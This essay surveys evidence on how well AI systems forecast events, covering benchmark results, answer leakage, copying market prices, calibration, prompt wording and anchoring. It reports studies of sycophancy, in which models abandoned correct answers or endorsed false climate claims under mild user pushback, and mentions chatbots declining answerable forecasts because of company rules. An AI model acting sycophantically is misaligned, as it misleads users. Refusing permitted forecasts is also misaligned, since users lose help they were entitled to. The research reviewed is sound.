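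In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that searched for news, made several forecasts and combined them. On average it was nearly as accurate as a crowd of competitive forecasters, and in some settings it was more accurate. On ForecastBench that summer, however, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 (lower is better), about the same as the median of a survey of the general public (0.121) and well behind 39 superforecasters (0.096). Its prompt included the crowd's forecasts, and the best model score without them was 0.136.

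By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so a difference of that size would be unsurprising if the two were equally accurate, though this doesn't prove that they are. The institute warns that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so comparing them with newer entries requires a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. It plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

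Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison on this point. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is reasonable. It says the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their numbers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news comes in. Karger and colleagues do describe a group stage, about halfway through the nine days, when forecasters could see and discuss each other's work. Still, they had little time to update in nine days.

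In February, Metaculus projected that AI would outperform its community of forecasters by April 2026 and its selected professionals by mid-2027. But it reports that the professionals still beat the bots in the tournament that ran from January to April. The ten best bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 on a scale that compares each entrant with the others. The margin of error on each average spanned about 8.5 points, so the order of those bots means little.

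On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that two AI models took the top places. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* was written during that Cup by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen. The forecaster thinks AI is now close to human performance, but that such contests compare the two less strictly than a head-to-head test would.

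Both news reports also mention a Preseen founder who turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. This is a kind of track record, but a bad one to generalise from, because journalists hear about rare huge wins and seldom about small losses. The size of a profit also depends on how much the bettor risked, as well as on the forecasts.

In November, Alexander (2026) concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. He means mainly specialised systems, and puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

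### A chatbot and a forecasting system

An app that answers a question in a few seconds may use the same language model as a tournament-winning system, but the winning system does far more work. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a system from FutureSearch. The writer asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three helper programs and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, and its reasons included the number of different cold viruses and the poor record of vaccine research.

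The Cassi system breaks each question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and filters the results by relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final number. Mantic, a British startup, gives its system data from behind paywalls. Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their past predictions to decide which ones to use.

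Search seems to matter a great deal, though not in every test. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another such system, calls effective search arguably the most important part of forecasting. But in 2024, Karger and colleagues found that adding news articles to the prompt didn't improve the models' scores. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus had eleven bots use the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools, and the differences between the bots' results were small enough to be due to chance.

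Many systems also correct their numbers afterwards. *AIA Forecaster* uses a method called Platt scaling, which uses past forecasts to estimate how far a system's numbers tend to be too close to 50% or too far from it. In a simple case, the correction raises the odds to a fixed power, which leaves a forecast of 50% unchanged. If past results suggest a power of 1.5, a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, because 4 to the power of 1.5 is 8.

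Such a system can give a forecast of 89% even if none of its models wrote that number. Someone who cares only about the track record can accept this, since the corrected numbers may score better than the ones the models wrote. But the good record then belongs to the whole system, so a newspaper that presses ChatGPT for a one-line answer can't cite Cassi's results as evidence that the answer is reliable.

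### How the answer can leak into the test

The quickest way to test a forecaster is to ask it about past events without telling it the results. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain why this method, called backtesting, often fails. Their main worry is leakage of the answer to the model, which can happen even when no document in its training data contains that answer.

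Sometimes the question alone reveals the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher can include that question in a 2025 backtest only because she died in 2022, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can therefore work out that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that a model could use this kind of clue to answer at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset and at least 10% of those in a later dataset.

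Search engines leak in other ways. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. One result was misdated. Another was old enough but explained how the Electoral College works, and the researchers think it ranked highly because of what happened later. Removing misdated pages wouldn't fix that ranking.

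A model's official knowledge cutoff is also unreliable. GPT-4o answered that there was no public record of a meeting in 2023 between Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping. When the researchers told it that its knowledge ran to November 2023, a month past the official cutoff, it gave the correct date of their meeting that November. The new instruction may have brought out a fact from the training data. But newspapers had discussed a November meeting in advance, and the researchers admit that the date might have been a guess. An answer obtained by pressing a model may therefore come from its training data, even if the model first answered that no record existed.

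Researchers can avoid most of these problems by asking only about events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench does. Paleka and colleagues credit it with fewer obvious leaks than other tests. They also concede they have no proof that the flaws they found raised anyone's scores. Some might help every model equally and leave the rankings unchanged.

Waiting for real events limits which forecasts can be scored, though. Only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that these tend to have short deadlines and come from datasets. Some of the test's questions require forecasts ten years ahead, which nobody can score until the 2030s.

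### Copying the crowd

Even a test about future events can expose a model to other people's forecasts. A model that finds the betting price for an event and repeats it will match the crowd without doing any forecasting. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts.

ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √*B*) for a Brier score of *B*, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus calculated that in August 2026 a forecaster who simply repeated the price from the prompt would have scored 70.9 on market questions. Of the 273 entries in the rankings, 204 scored no higher. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6.

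ForecastBench also ran its own basic models on the same questions with and without the market price. Without it they averaged 51.5, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With it they scored 68.1, which is still lower than if they had copied the price exactly. These results are a reason to be wary of pressing a bare chatbot on a question that has no market, though they pool 30 runs and don't describe the newest models alone.

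Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, which was ten days newer and slightly more accurate than the price in the prompts. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the newer price, and none was significantly better once he allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The humans had also seen the older price, and one of them wrote that it looked "about right".

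The Financial Times tested an AI system on decisions by the US Federal Reserve, and Good Judgment reports that the system only matched the market. In its explanations, the system listed market prices among its main sources. Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who put the chance of a rate cut in September 2025 at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but their Brier score for that one decision was 0.0064 better than that of a 92% forecast. If the Fed had held rates, they would have received the worst possible score.

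If a user only wants a good forecast, it may not matter that the chatbot copied a market price, since it still saved them a search. It matters more when the user wants to know how well the chatbot would forecast something that has no market price, such as whether a small firm will keep its biggest client. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose giving models the crowd's forecast openly and measuring how much they improve on it.

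### One answer has no calibration

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and a small set is weak evidence of it. Suppose a chatbot gives ten separate events a 90% chance each, and seven happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time. If only 70 out of 100 such events happen, bad luck is no longer a believable explanation.

A single forecast also belongs to several sets, each with its own track record. If a chatbot gives a Senate candidate a 70% chance of winning, that is one of its 70% forecasts on all subjects, one of its election forecasts, and perhaps one of the forecasts it gave only after refusing. The chatbot could be well calibrated across all its 70% forecasts but badly overconfident in those it first refused to give, so a reader deciding how far to trust one of these needs the track record for that set.

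The better forecaster can even look worse calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of them does, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has told us nothing about which cardinal to expect. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but gave more useful advice. The second forecaster does get a better Brier score, about 0.0085 against the first's 0.0099, where lower is better.

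That difference is tiny, and they warn about this too. When events are rare, even a perfect forecaster can improve the average Brier score only slightly. Suppose half the questions in a test are close to coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events who answered 50% on everything else would score 0.125. A forecaster with no special insight into the rare events who cut the score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 would score about 0.10 and rank higher. Someone who wants warnings of rare disasters might still prefer the first forecaster.

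Rankings can also reward gambling. Suppose twenty questions all depend on who wins a toss-up election. A forecaster who answers 50% to all of them is certain to score 0.25. One who treats a particular winner as certain will score 0 or 1, which is worse on average. But if ten forecasters each pick a winner at random, at least one will almost certainly get a perfect score and rank first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a human contest who said he had shaped his answers to maximise his chance of winning, not the accuracy of each one. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. If a newspaper forces ten chatbots to name the next pope and then celebrates the one that got it right, it is judging them on a single event.

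### Questions that tournaments leave out

A good result on a few hundred tournament questions doesn't show that the same model would do well on other kinds of question. Tournament questions need a clear answer by a known date, and many already have a crowd forecast. Chatbots also refuse to predict whether a girlfriend will forgive someone or which share will do best over ten years. There may be no useful statistics for the first, and no one will score the second until the ten years are up.

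Tournament questions can be narrow in other ways. Paleka and colleagues note that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench's original collection came from a single database of conflicts and protests. Karger and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing equally from each of their nine sources. Alexander reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a market crash, than on ordinary ones. He also thinks that both AI and human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI.

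Tournament scores also don't show which questions a model would have declined if it could, because prompts like ForecastBench's require a number every time. Suppose a model would have declined 5% of the questions, and its forced answers to those averaged a poor 0.40. If the rest averaged 0.137, the overall score would still be a respectable 0.15. Pan and colleagues found that forced answers to questions of fact were worse than volunteered ones. If the same is true of forecasts, a model's overall score will overstate the accuracy of its forced answers.

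How well a chatbot's tournament record carries over to its pressed answers depends on why it refused. A chatbot may decline to forecast a Senate race because of a company rule, even though polls, past results and a betting market are available. Tournaments include many such questions, so their results are fairly good evidence of how well the same system could forecast if it answered. They are much weaker evidence when the chatbot declined because it had no relevant information. Researchers can check how consistent a model's forecasts are with one another before any outcomes are known, but they need outcomes to calculate *x*, the average score of the pressed answers.

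## Whether the way of asking changes the forecast

If a chatbot gives Bose about a 40% chance of winning the Harbour Prize however the reader asks, the figure probably reflects what the model has learned about the novelists. If the figure ranges from 20% to 70% depending on the wording, it mostly reflects the wording. People who distrust answers given under pressure expect the figure to change with the wording, while people who think the model already had a forecast when it refused expect it to stay fairly stable. People who care only about the track record can accept some variation, but they have to choose one wording before they start scoring forecasts, because the record measures how accurate the model is with that particular prompt.

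A neutral prompt such as "Give one percentage" contains nothing about Bose, so any change it causes in the forecast is a side effect of the format. A directional prompt such as "I think Bose has this" states the user's own view, and the model may shift its forecast toward it.

### Thirty-eight ways to ask for a percentage

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* provides the broadest evidence on neutral pressing. The researchers took 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. All resolved in December 2024, after the models' training text ended. The researchers put each question to four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B), using a basic prompt that requested a percentage and 37 variations of that prompt. They then subtracted the basic prompt's Brier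 score from each variation's score for the same question and model.

The table shows nine of the 37 variations. A minus sign means the forecasts got more accurate. The last column gives the average distance of the forecasts from 50%, which was 13.4 points with the basic prompt.

| What the prompt added | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" | −0.014 | 15.2 |
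| Start from how often similar events happened | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| The role of a superforecaster | −0.001 | 17.1 |
| Permission to give no forecast | 0.000 | 14.7 |
| "This is very important to my career" | +0.004 | 13.4 |
| A $100 tip for a perfect forecast | +0.006 | 16.0 |
| Start from a prior probability and update it with each piece of evidence | +0.030 | 19.9 |
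| Write five candidate answers and select the best | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant, and both made the forecasts worse. The margin of error on each figure was about 0.011 either way, so the trial could have missed small improvements. A simpler analysis found that asking about 100 similar cases, starting from past frequencies, and naming a general principle first each improved the score by 0.015 to 0.019. But that analysis treats every forecast as independent, although four models answering the same question will often be wrong together. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227 overall, not far below the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% would score, so even the largest of these gains would have left them mediocre.

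In one of the harmful prompts, the researchers told the models to update step by step, as Bayes' rule prescribes. The forecasts moved furthest from 50% without getting more accurate. The researchers suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian reasoning without doing it properly. A model could go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose it starts at even odds and lists three reasons, each of which doubles the odds. It ends at 8 to 1, or 89%. If the three reasons are the same reason in different words, it should have ended at 2 to 1, or 67%.

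Asking for several candidate answers also reduced accuracy in a later test on newer models. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models probability problems with a calculable answer. Asking for a weight beside each of several candidate estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. The error changed by only about 0.05 points depending on whether Jhang used those weights or took a plain average, so the request for weights changed the estimates themselves. A journalist who asks for five scenarios with a likelihood for each, hoping for a more careful answer, may get a worse one.

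### Tips, emotional appeals and permission to abstain

The tip offered in the forecasting trial rewarded exaggeration. The prompt promised $100 for a perfect forecast of 0% or 100%, and $2 less for each point closer to the middle, down to nothing at 50%. Under that rule, a forecaster who believed the chance was 70% would do best by saying 100%. The models' forecasts were 2.6 points further from 50% than with the basic prompt, but still far short of 0% or 100%. Neither the tip nor a user's plea that a career depended on the answer detectably changed accuracy.

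Researchers at the Wharton business school have run similar experiments on questions with known answers. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that being polite to a model or restricting the form of its answer sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, with effects that were hard to predict. The team also tested threats and tips on questions of this kind. A threat might make a model take more care over a chemistry problem it can solve, but it can't tell the model who will win next month's election, so the tip in the forecasting trial is more relevant evidence.

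The trial's most useful evidence on pressing may come from the prompt that let the models abstain. That prompt produced about 38% of all the missing forecasts, which works out at roughly 159 of its 400 requests (40%), compared with about 2% of requests for the other prompts. Permission to decline therefore made the models much less likely to give a number, but their accuracy on the questions they still answered was almost the same as with the basic prompt. The basic prompt had also extracted forecasts on nearly all the questions they skipped. Comparing those forecasts with the rest would show whether the models had declined the right questions, a test that Pan and colleagues ran on factual questions.

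In a second study, the researchers combined the better prompts, added others from AI companies and published papers, and included two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the 18 new prompts reliably improved accuracy. One required a probability and offered the base rate as a fallback, much as ForecastBench does, and its effect (+0.006) was within the margin of error. A long prompt written by superforecasters, which asked for odds under several conditions, made forecasts significantly less accurate (+0.023).

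### The same average score from different forecasts

These results are reassuring for anyone using a few hundred forecasts, but less so for a reader with only one, because individual forecasts can move a lot while the average score stays the same. With the plea about the user's career, the average change in score was zero in the simpler analysis, but the changes on single questions had a standard deviation of 0.091. Moving a forecast from 50% to 60% changes its Brier score by 0.09 if the event happens and by 0.11 if it doesn't. So the plea, which contained no information about the event, came with shifts of roughly ten percentage points on many questions, or bigger shifts on fewer of them.

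Some wordings also raised or lowered all the forecasts together. In the second study, one combination of prompts about past frequencies produced an average forecast of 38.4%, while the superforecasters' long prompt produced 50% on the same questions. A reader who asked only one of those questions would get a noticeably different answer depending on the prompt.

The wording may not explain all of the variation in the forecasts. The researchers had turned random sampling off, but a commercial model can still give slightly different replies to identical requests. To isolate the effect of the wording, a researcher first has to know how much the forecast varies when the same request is repeated.

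### How much a forecast changes between runs

Recent systems give fairly steady forecasts when asked the same question repeatedly. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tests a forecasting system that uses GPT-5.4 or its smaller version. Its developers ran the system five times on each of 50 questions from the betting site Polymarket. On 94% to 96% of the questions, the standard deviation of the five forecasts was below 10 percentage points. Two runs with the same prompt can still differ by ten points. The system also makes the model list separate factors and judge the strength of each, so its forecasts may vary less than a chatbot's answers to a one-line question in an app.

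*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports even closer agreement. The researchers asked a model for a forecast three times for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the total variance lay between responses rather than between repeats. Because variance is a squared quantity, the remaining 4% means that the typical spread between repeats was √0.04, or a fifth, of the overall spread. If the forecasts as a whole had a standard deviation of 20 points, repeats of the same forecast would have a standard deviation of about 4.

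Yes-or-no conclusions are less stable. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents analysed simulated market data and decided whether returns were predictable. For three leading models, all three runs on identical data reached the same conclusion in 70% to 85% of samples. For the smaller Qwen3-32B, all three agreed in 45% of samples in one condition and 15% in the other. The agents were analysing data, not forecasting an event, but any flat answer has the same weakness. A random shift in a model's estimate from 48% to 52% flips its answer from no to yes, and pressing it to name one outcome likewise makes a small shift look like a reversal.

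### Asking the question backwards

Someone who gives Bose a 40% chance of winning should give Bose a 60% chance of not winning. But if a model is asked the two questions in separate chats, its answers may not add up to 100%. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested this on three small open models by swapping a claim for its opposite and reversing every probability in the prompt to match. On 2,304 cases from a simulated social network, Qwen3-4B's two answers added up to 118% on average. In a controlled test with all three models, the mismatch was two to ten times as large as the change caused by rewording the claim while keeping its meaning.

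A total above 1 means the model leans towards whichever claim it reads. With an excess of 0.18, it might give 60% to "the token is red" and 58% to "the token is blue" when the token must be one or the other. Imel and Qi corrected this by averaging each answer with 100% minus the other answer. Here that gives (60 + (100 − 58)) / 2, or 51%, for red. The corrected answers always sum to 100%, but they can still be wrong. In the last round of their simulation, they beat the answers from the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models.

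Larger models seem to do better on real forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tested models on events from betting markets, found that most models' calibration stayed stable when the prompt varied, and that most handled mutually exclusive outcomes correctly. But individual forecasts can change even when calibration or the average Brier score stays the same.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) says related forecasts normally contradict each other, because systems usually ask about each event separately. Its toy example gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one, so at least one figure is wrong. Changing the 50% to 40% would remove the contradiction, but the 40% might be the worse estimate. The researchers suggest comparing the evidence and reasoning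 behind the two forecasts before deciding which to change.

A reader can run the same check before the event. If a chatbot first declines to forecast and then gives Bose a 60% chance, the reader can open a new chat and ask for the chance that someone else wins. An answer near 40% is consistent with the first, but it doesn't show that the forecast is good, since a chatbot that answered 50% to both questions would also pass. If the answer is near 60%, the wording of the question affected at least one of the figures.

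### Why chatbots agree with their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that post-training rewards replies people prefer, often using a second model to predict their choices. Both the people and the second model rate replies higher when they affirm the user, so the chatbot learns to agree, sometimes even when the user is wrong.

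*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues had documented the behaviour by 2023, when the models they tested changed their answers after users disagreed. It also cites later work by Fanous and colleagues, who found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions. In 14.7% of cases, the model changed a right answer to a wrong one. A model that changes its answer after an objection may be correcting a mistake, so the higher figure is not the rate at which objections made answers worse.

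In November 2026, UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London published a test of newer models on climate science. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by making up evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers, and some even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

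Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first, mild sign of disagreement. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, the models got about 90% of straightforward questions right, and repeated challenges cut that by 31 to 35 percentage points. On those figures, a model asked 100 questions would keep most of its roughly 90 right answers but lose 31 to 35, about 25 to 28 of them at the first objection.

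Established facts should be the easiest answers to defend. The same report includes questions closer to forecasting, about whether two climate policies would reinforce each other, interfere with each other or simply add up. The models averaged 33.8% on these, and Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* puts random guessing at 33.3%. A model that is guessing has no good reason to hold its position when a user objects, though the challenges in the experiment concerned facts the models knew.

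### Opposite nudges

A model that changes its answer after a challenge might have changed it anyway if asked the same question again. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid this problem by using two otherwise identical prompts for each question, one suggesting an answer and the other suggesting its opposite. They tested six models on moral conflicts from Reddit, comparisons between two written answers, and debate questions such as whether video games make kids smarter. Each model had to reply with a single word or letter.

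Their score compares how often the model gives an answer when nudged towards it with how often it gives the same answer when nudged away. It is the base-10 logarithm of the first rate divided by the second, so zero means the nudge makes no difference. On the Reddit conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, which means it gave a verdict about 1.3 times as often when nudged towards it as when nudged away. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, or about 3.3 times as often.

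Firmer nudges generally worked better, and commands were the most reliable kind. When Llama 4 Scout had to say which of two written answers was better, firm commands produced a score of 1.83, a ratio of about 68, while nudges phrased as questions had almost no effect. The commands in this experiment included the wanted answer, so the results count against a demand like "Admit it, Bose is going to win" but not against a neutral one like "Name one winner."

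One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, tended to move away from the user's suggestion on the debate questions, most of all when the user sounded certain. A reporter who assumes the answer leans toward their own suggestion, and adjusts for that, would correct Haiku's answer in the wrong direction.

Telling the models not to be sycophantic worked poorly and made some worse. Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with a fixed series of steps, illustrated with ten examples. The steps required the model to consider what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite. With firm nudges, this method cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. Someone who wants a forecast will find it easier to leave out the suggestion.

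### A hint can also be evidence

A chatbot should sometimes shift its forecast in response to what the reader says. If the reader mentions that Bose withdrew from the shortlist this morning, the forecast should drop to nearly zero. Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is a failure of this useful ability, in which the model gives a bare assertion more weight than it deserves. They put multiple-choice knowledge questions to Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna), adding a claim in favour of a particular wrong answer and varying who made it.

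The models followed the claim most often when it came from an apparently credible source, less often when it came from the user, and least often when it came from a neutral third party. Telling the models that only a grader checking facts, and not the user, would see the reply made little difference. A wish to please someone who is watching therefore explains these shifts poorly, whatever part human approval played in training.

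The model that was less swayed by users was also less swayed by evidence. In a test where half the claims were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. A chatbot that keeps its forecast under pressure may therefore be well informed, or it may be slow to change any answer.

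Updating is harder to tell from flattery in a forecast than in an answer to a knowledge question, where the researcher can look up whether the user was right. A user who says "I think Bose will win" in October might have read all four novels and know a juror, or might just like Bose. Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether it turns out correct, and the same rule suits forecasts. If the user gives no reason for an opinion, the chatbot should shift its forecast only slightly at most, even if Bose goes on to win.

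### Numbers in the question

A user can also steer a model's answer by mentioning a number. People estimating a quantity tend to stay near any figure they have just heard, even an arbitrary one, which psychologists call anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) compares this to guessing a company's share price after someone has mentioned $300. The researchers found the same effect in language models. Making a model reason before answering reduced it more than anything else they tried, but did not remove it.

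Jhang's study includes a careful way to measure the effect. Each question appears with a high number, 1.5 times the true answer, and with a low one, the true answer divided by 1.5. In one version the number comes from an unrelated random-number generator, and in another from a "reliable reference source". The index of anchoring is

[ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)].

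The anchoring index is 0 if the model ignores the anchors and 1 if it copies them. In an invented example, the true answer is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67, and the model's estimates are 110 and 95. The index is then ln(110/95) / ln(150/66.7), or about 0.18. A sensible model would have a higher index when the anchors come from a reliable source than when they are random.

Earlier findings disagree on whether better models resist anchors. Jhang cites two studies in which reasoning models were less susceptible, and one in which stronger GPT models stayed susceptible even when told to ignore the number. A model's confidence may matter more than its ability. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and were susceptible when they weren't, regardless of whether they were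 accurate. If this carries over to forecasts, a casual "I'd have said 70%" would distort the answer most when the model is unsure, as in a close race.

These experiments used questions with known answers, and there is little direct evidence on forecasts. One of the 38 prompts in the trial included sample forecasts of 65%, 40% and 55% on other subjects. The models' average forecast was 47.2% with that prompt and 45.3% with the basic one. The average moved towards the samples, but several prompts without sample numbers moved it just as far. The ForecastBench results showed that models also follow betting prices very closely when researchers put them in the prompt, but a betting price is good evidence, so following it isn't a bias. A fair test would need a number that carries no information, such as one chosen at random.

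### "Are you sure?" and "just tell me"

A questioner can give a hint without meaning to. In conversation, people ask "are you sure?" mostly when they doubt the answer, so a listener can reasonably treat the question as a sign of error. Suppose users ask it after 30% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones (both figures invented). A model that was 70% confident should then multiply its odds of 7 to 3 by a third, which gives 7 to 9, or 44%, so it would be right to reconsider. If it treated a second "are you sure?" as fresh evidence, its confidence would fall to 21%, even though the user had added no information.

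A user who questions a forecast usually doesn't know the outcome either, so they are equally likely to question it whether it will turn out right or wrong. The model should therefore stay at 70%. But if the model has learned from conversations about facts that doubt signals a mistake, it may react the same way to doubt about a forecast. The UNESCO results make that plausible, since most of the answers that changed did so after only mild disagreement.

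The effect of "just tell me" depends on what the chatbot has already said. If it has only listed the four novelists, the user is asking for a choice without favouring anyone. If it has said "probably Bose", the phrase suggests that the user wanted a different answer. If it has said the contest is too close to call, the user is asking for more confidence, and the chatbot may raise the same favourite's chance from 55% to 80%. That change would be visible only if the chatbot gave a percentage as well as a name.

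Choosing when to stop asking can also bias the result, even if every message is neutral. Suppose a model names Bose in 60% of new chats and Costa in 40%. A reporter who suspects Costa will win opens new chats until one names Costa, up to a limit of three. The chance of getting Costa at least once is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, nearly double the 40% chance in a single chat.

### Measuring the effect of a hint

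A journalist or researcher can measure how much hints change a forecast by asking the same question with opposite hints. Each run needs a new conversation, with the app's memory off, because telling a model to ignore an earlier remark doesn't remove it. Every run should use the same neutral demand, such as "Give one percentage for the chance that Bose wins." Some runs add nothing else, while others add "I think Bose will win" or "I think Bose will lose", in matching words and with no reasons. The difference between the average answers to the two hints measures their effect.

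The order of the runs also matters. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) warns that the same version of a model, with the same prompt and settings, may behave differently at another time. If someone runs all the prompts with favourable hints on Monday morning and all those with unfavourable hints on Friday night, the difference in timing could explain part of the gap between the forecasts. Running the prompts in random order within the same hour or two avoids this. Turning web search off, or pasting the same articles into every run, prevents one group from happening to find better news.

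The results below are invented. Each row covers 20 conversations.

| Version of the prompt | Refusals | Average chance for Bose | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 12 | 42% | 5 |
| Neutral demand | 0 | 41% | 5 |
| Neutral demand in other words | 0 | 44% | 5 |
| Neutral demand, plus "I think Bose will win" | 0 | 56% | 6 |
| Neutral demand, plus "I think Bose will lose" | 0 | 33% | 6 |
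| Neutral demand, plus bookmakers' odds of even money on Bose | 0 | 49% | 5 |

The hints moved the average forecasts 23 points apart. With 20 runs on each side, the standard error of that difference is √(6²/20 + 6²/20), or about 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 19 to 27. Changing the neutral wording moved the average by 3 points, with an interval from about 0 to 6, so chance could explain it. In this invented case, directional pressing changes the forecast a great deal, while neutral pressing hardly changes it. The eight volunteered answers also agree with the pressed ones, which is some evidence that pressing produced the same estimate the chatbot would have volunteered, although there is no way to see what it would have forecast in the 12 refused runs without being pressed.

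The last row helps distinguish a model with good judgement from one that ignores all new information. Even money implies a chance of about 50%, or a little less after the bookmaker's margin, so the model's 8-point move towards it was reasonable. But the model moved 15 points when the user said, without evidence, that Bose would win, so it gives an unsupported opinion more weight than a betting market. A model that gave the same forecast whichever opinion the user hinted at would look better, unless it also ignored the odds.

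To test whether it matters that the *user* holds the opinion, *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's probability when the prompt contains no opinion, a third party's opinion and the user's own. If "a friend of mine thinks Bose will win" moves the forecast as far as "I think Bose will win", the model is responding to the claim regardless of who makes it. BASIL measures the shift in log odds, so a move from 90% to 99% counts as much larger than one from 50% to 59%. This suits forecasts near 0% or 100%, where a few points can matter a lot.

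The same test works if the model gives a name instead of a percentage, but names can exaggerate the effect of how the question is asked. If the model gives Bose a 41% chance and Adler 38%, a small nudge towards Adler could change the name in every run. It is worth collecting both, to see how far the estimate moved and whether the headline forecast changed.

One question is also weak evidence of how a model behaves in general. Over 50 or 100 questions, researchers should average the gaps both with and without their signs, because a model that moves toward hints about sport and away from hints about politics could have a signed average of zero. Once the events are over, they can score the answers to every version. If the true chance was 41%, answering 56% adds (0.56 − 0.41)², or 0.0225, to the expected Brier score, and answering 33% adds 0.0064. The first increase is about two-thirds of that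 caused by the worst prompt in the trial of 38.

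## Whether a belief lies behind the number

Suppose a chatbot first refuses to forecast, then gives Bose a 41% chance even when the reader words the demand neutrally. Many people would say that 41% is what the model "really thinks". The view that a refusal hides a forecast assumes something like this, because a reply can only report an estimate that exists apart from the reply. Scoring forecasts doesn't require that assumption. But if the model has a settled estimate, its other answers about Bose should be consistent with 41%, which readers can check.

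### Degrees of confidence in a language model

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a claim a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally, whether such statements could be true, and whether current tests could show that they are.

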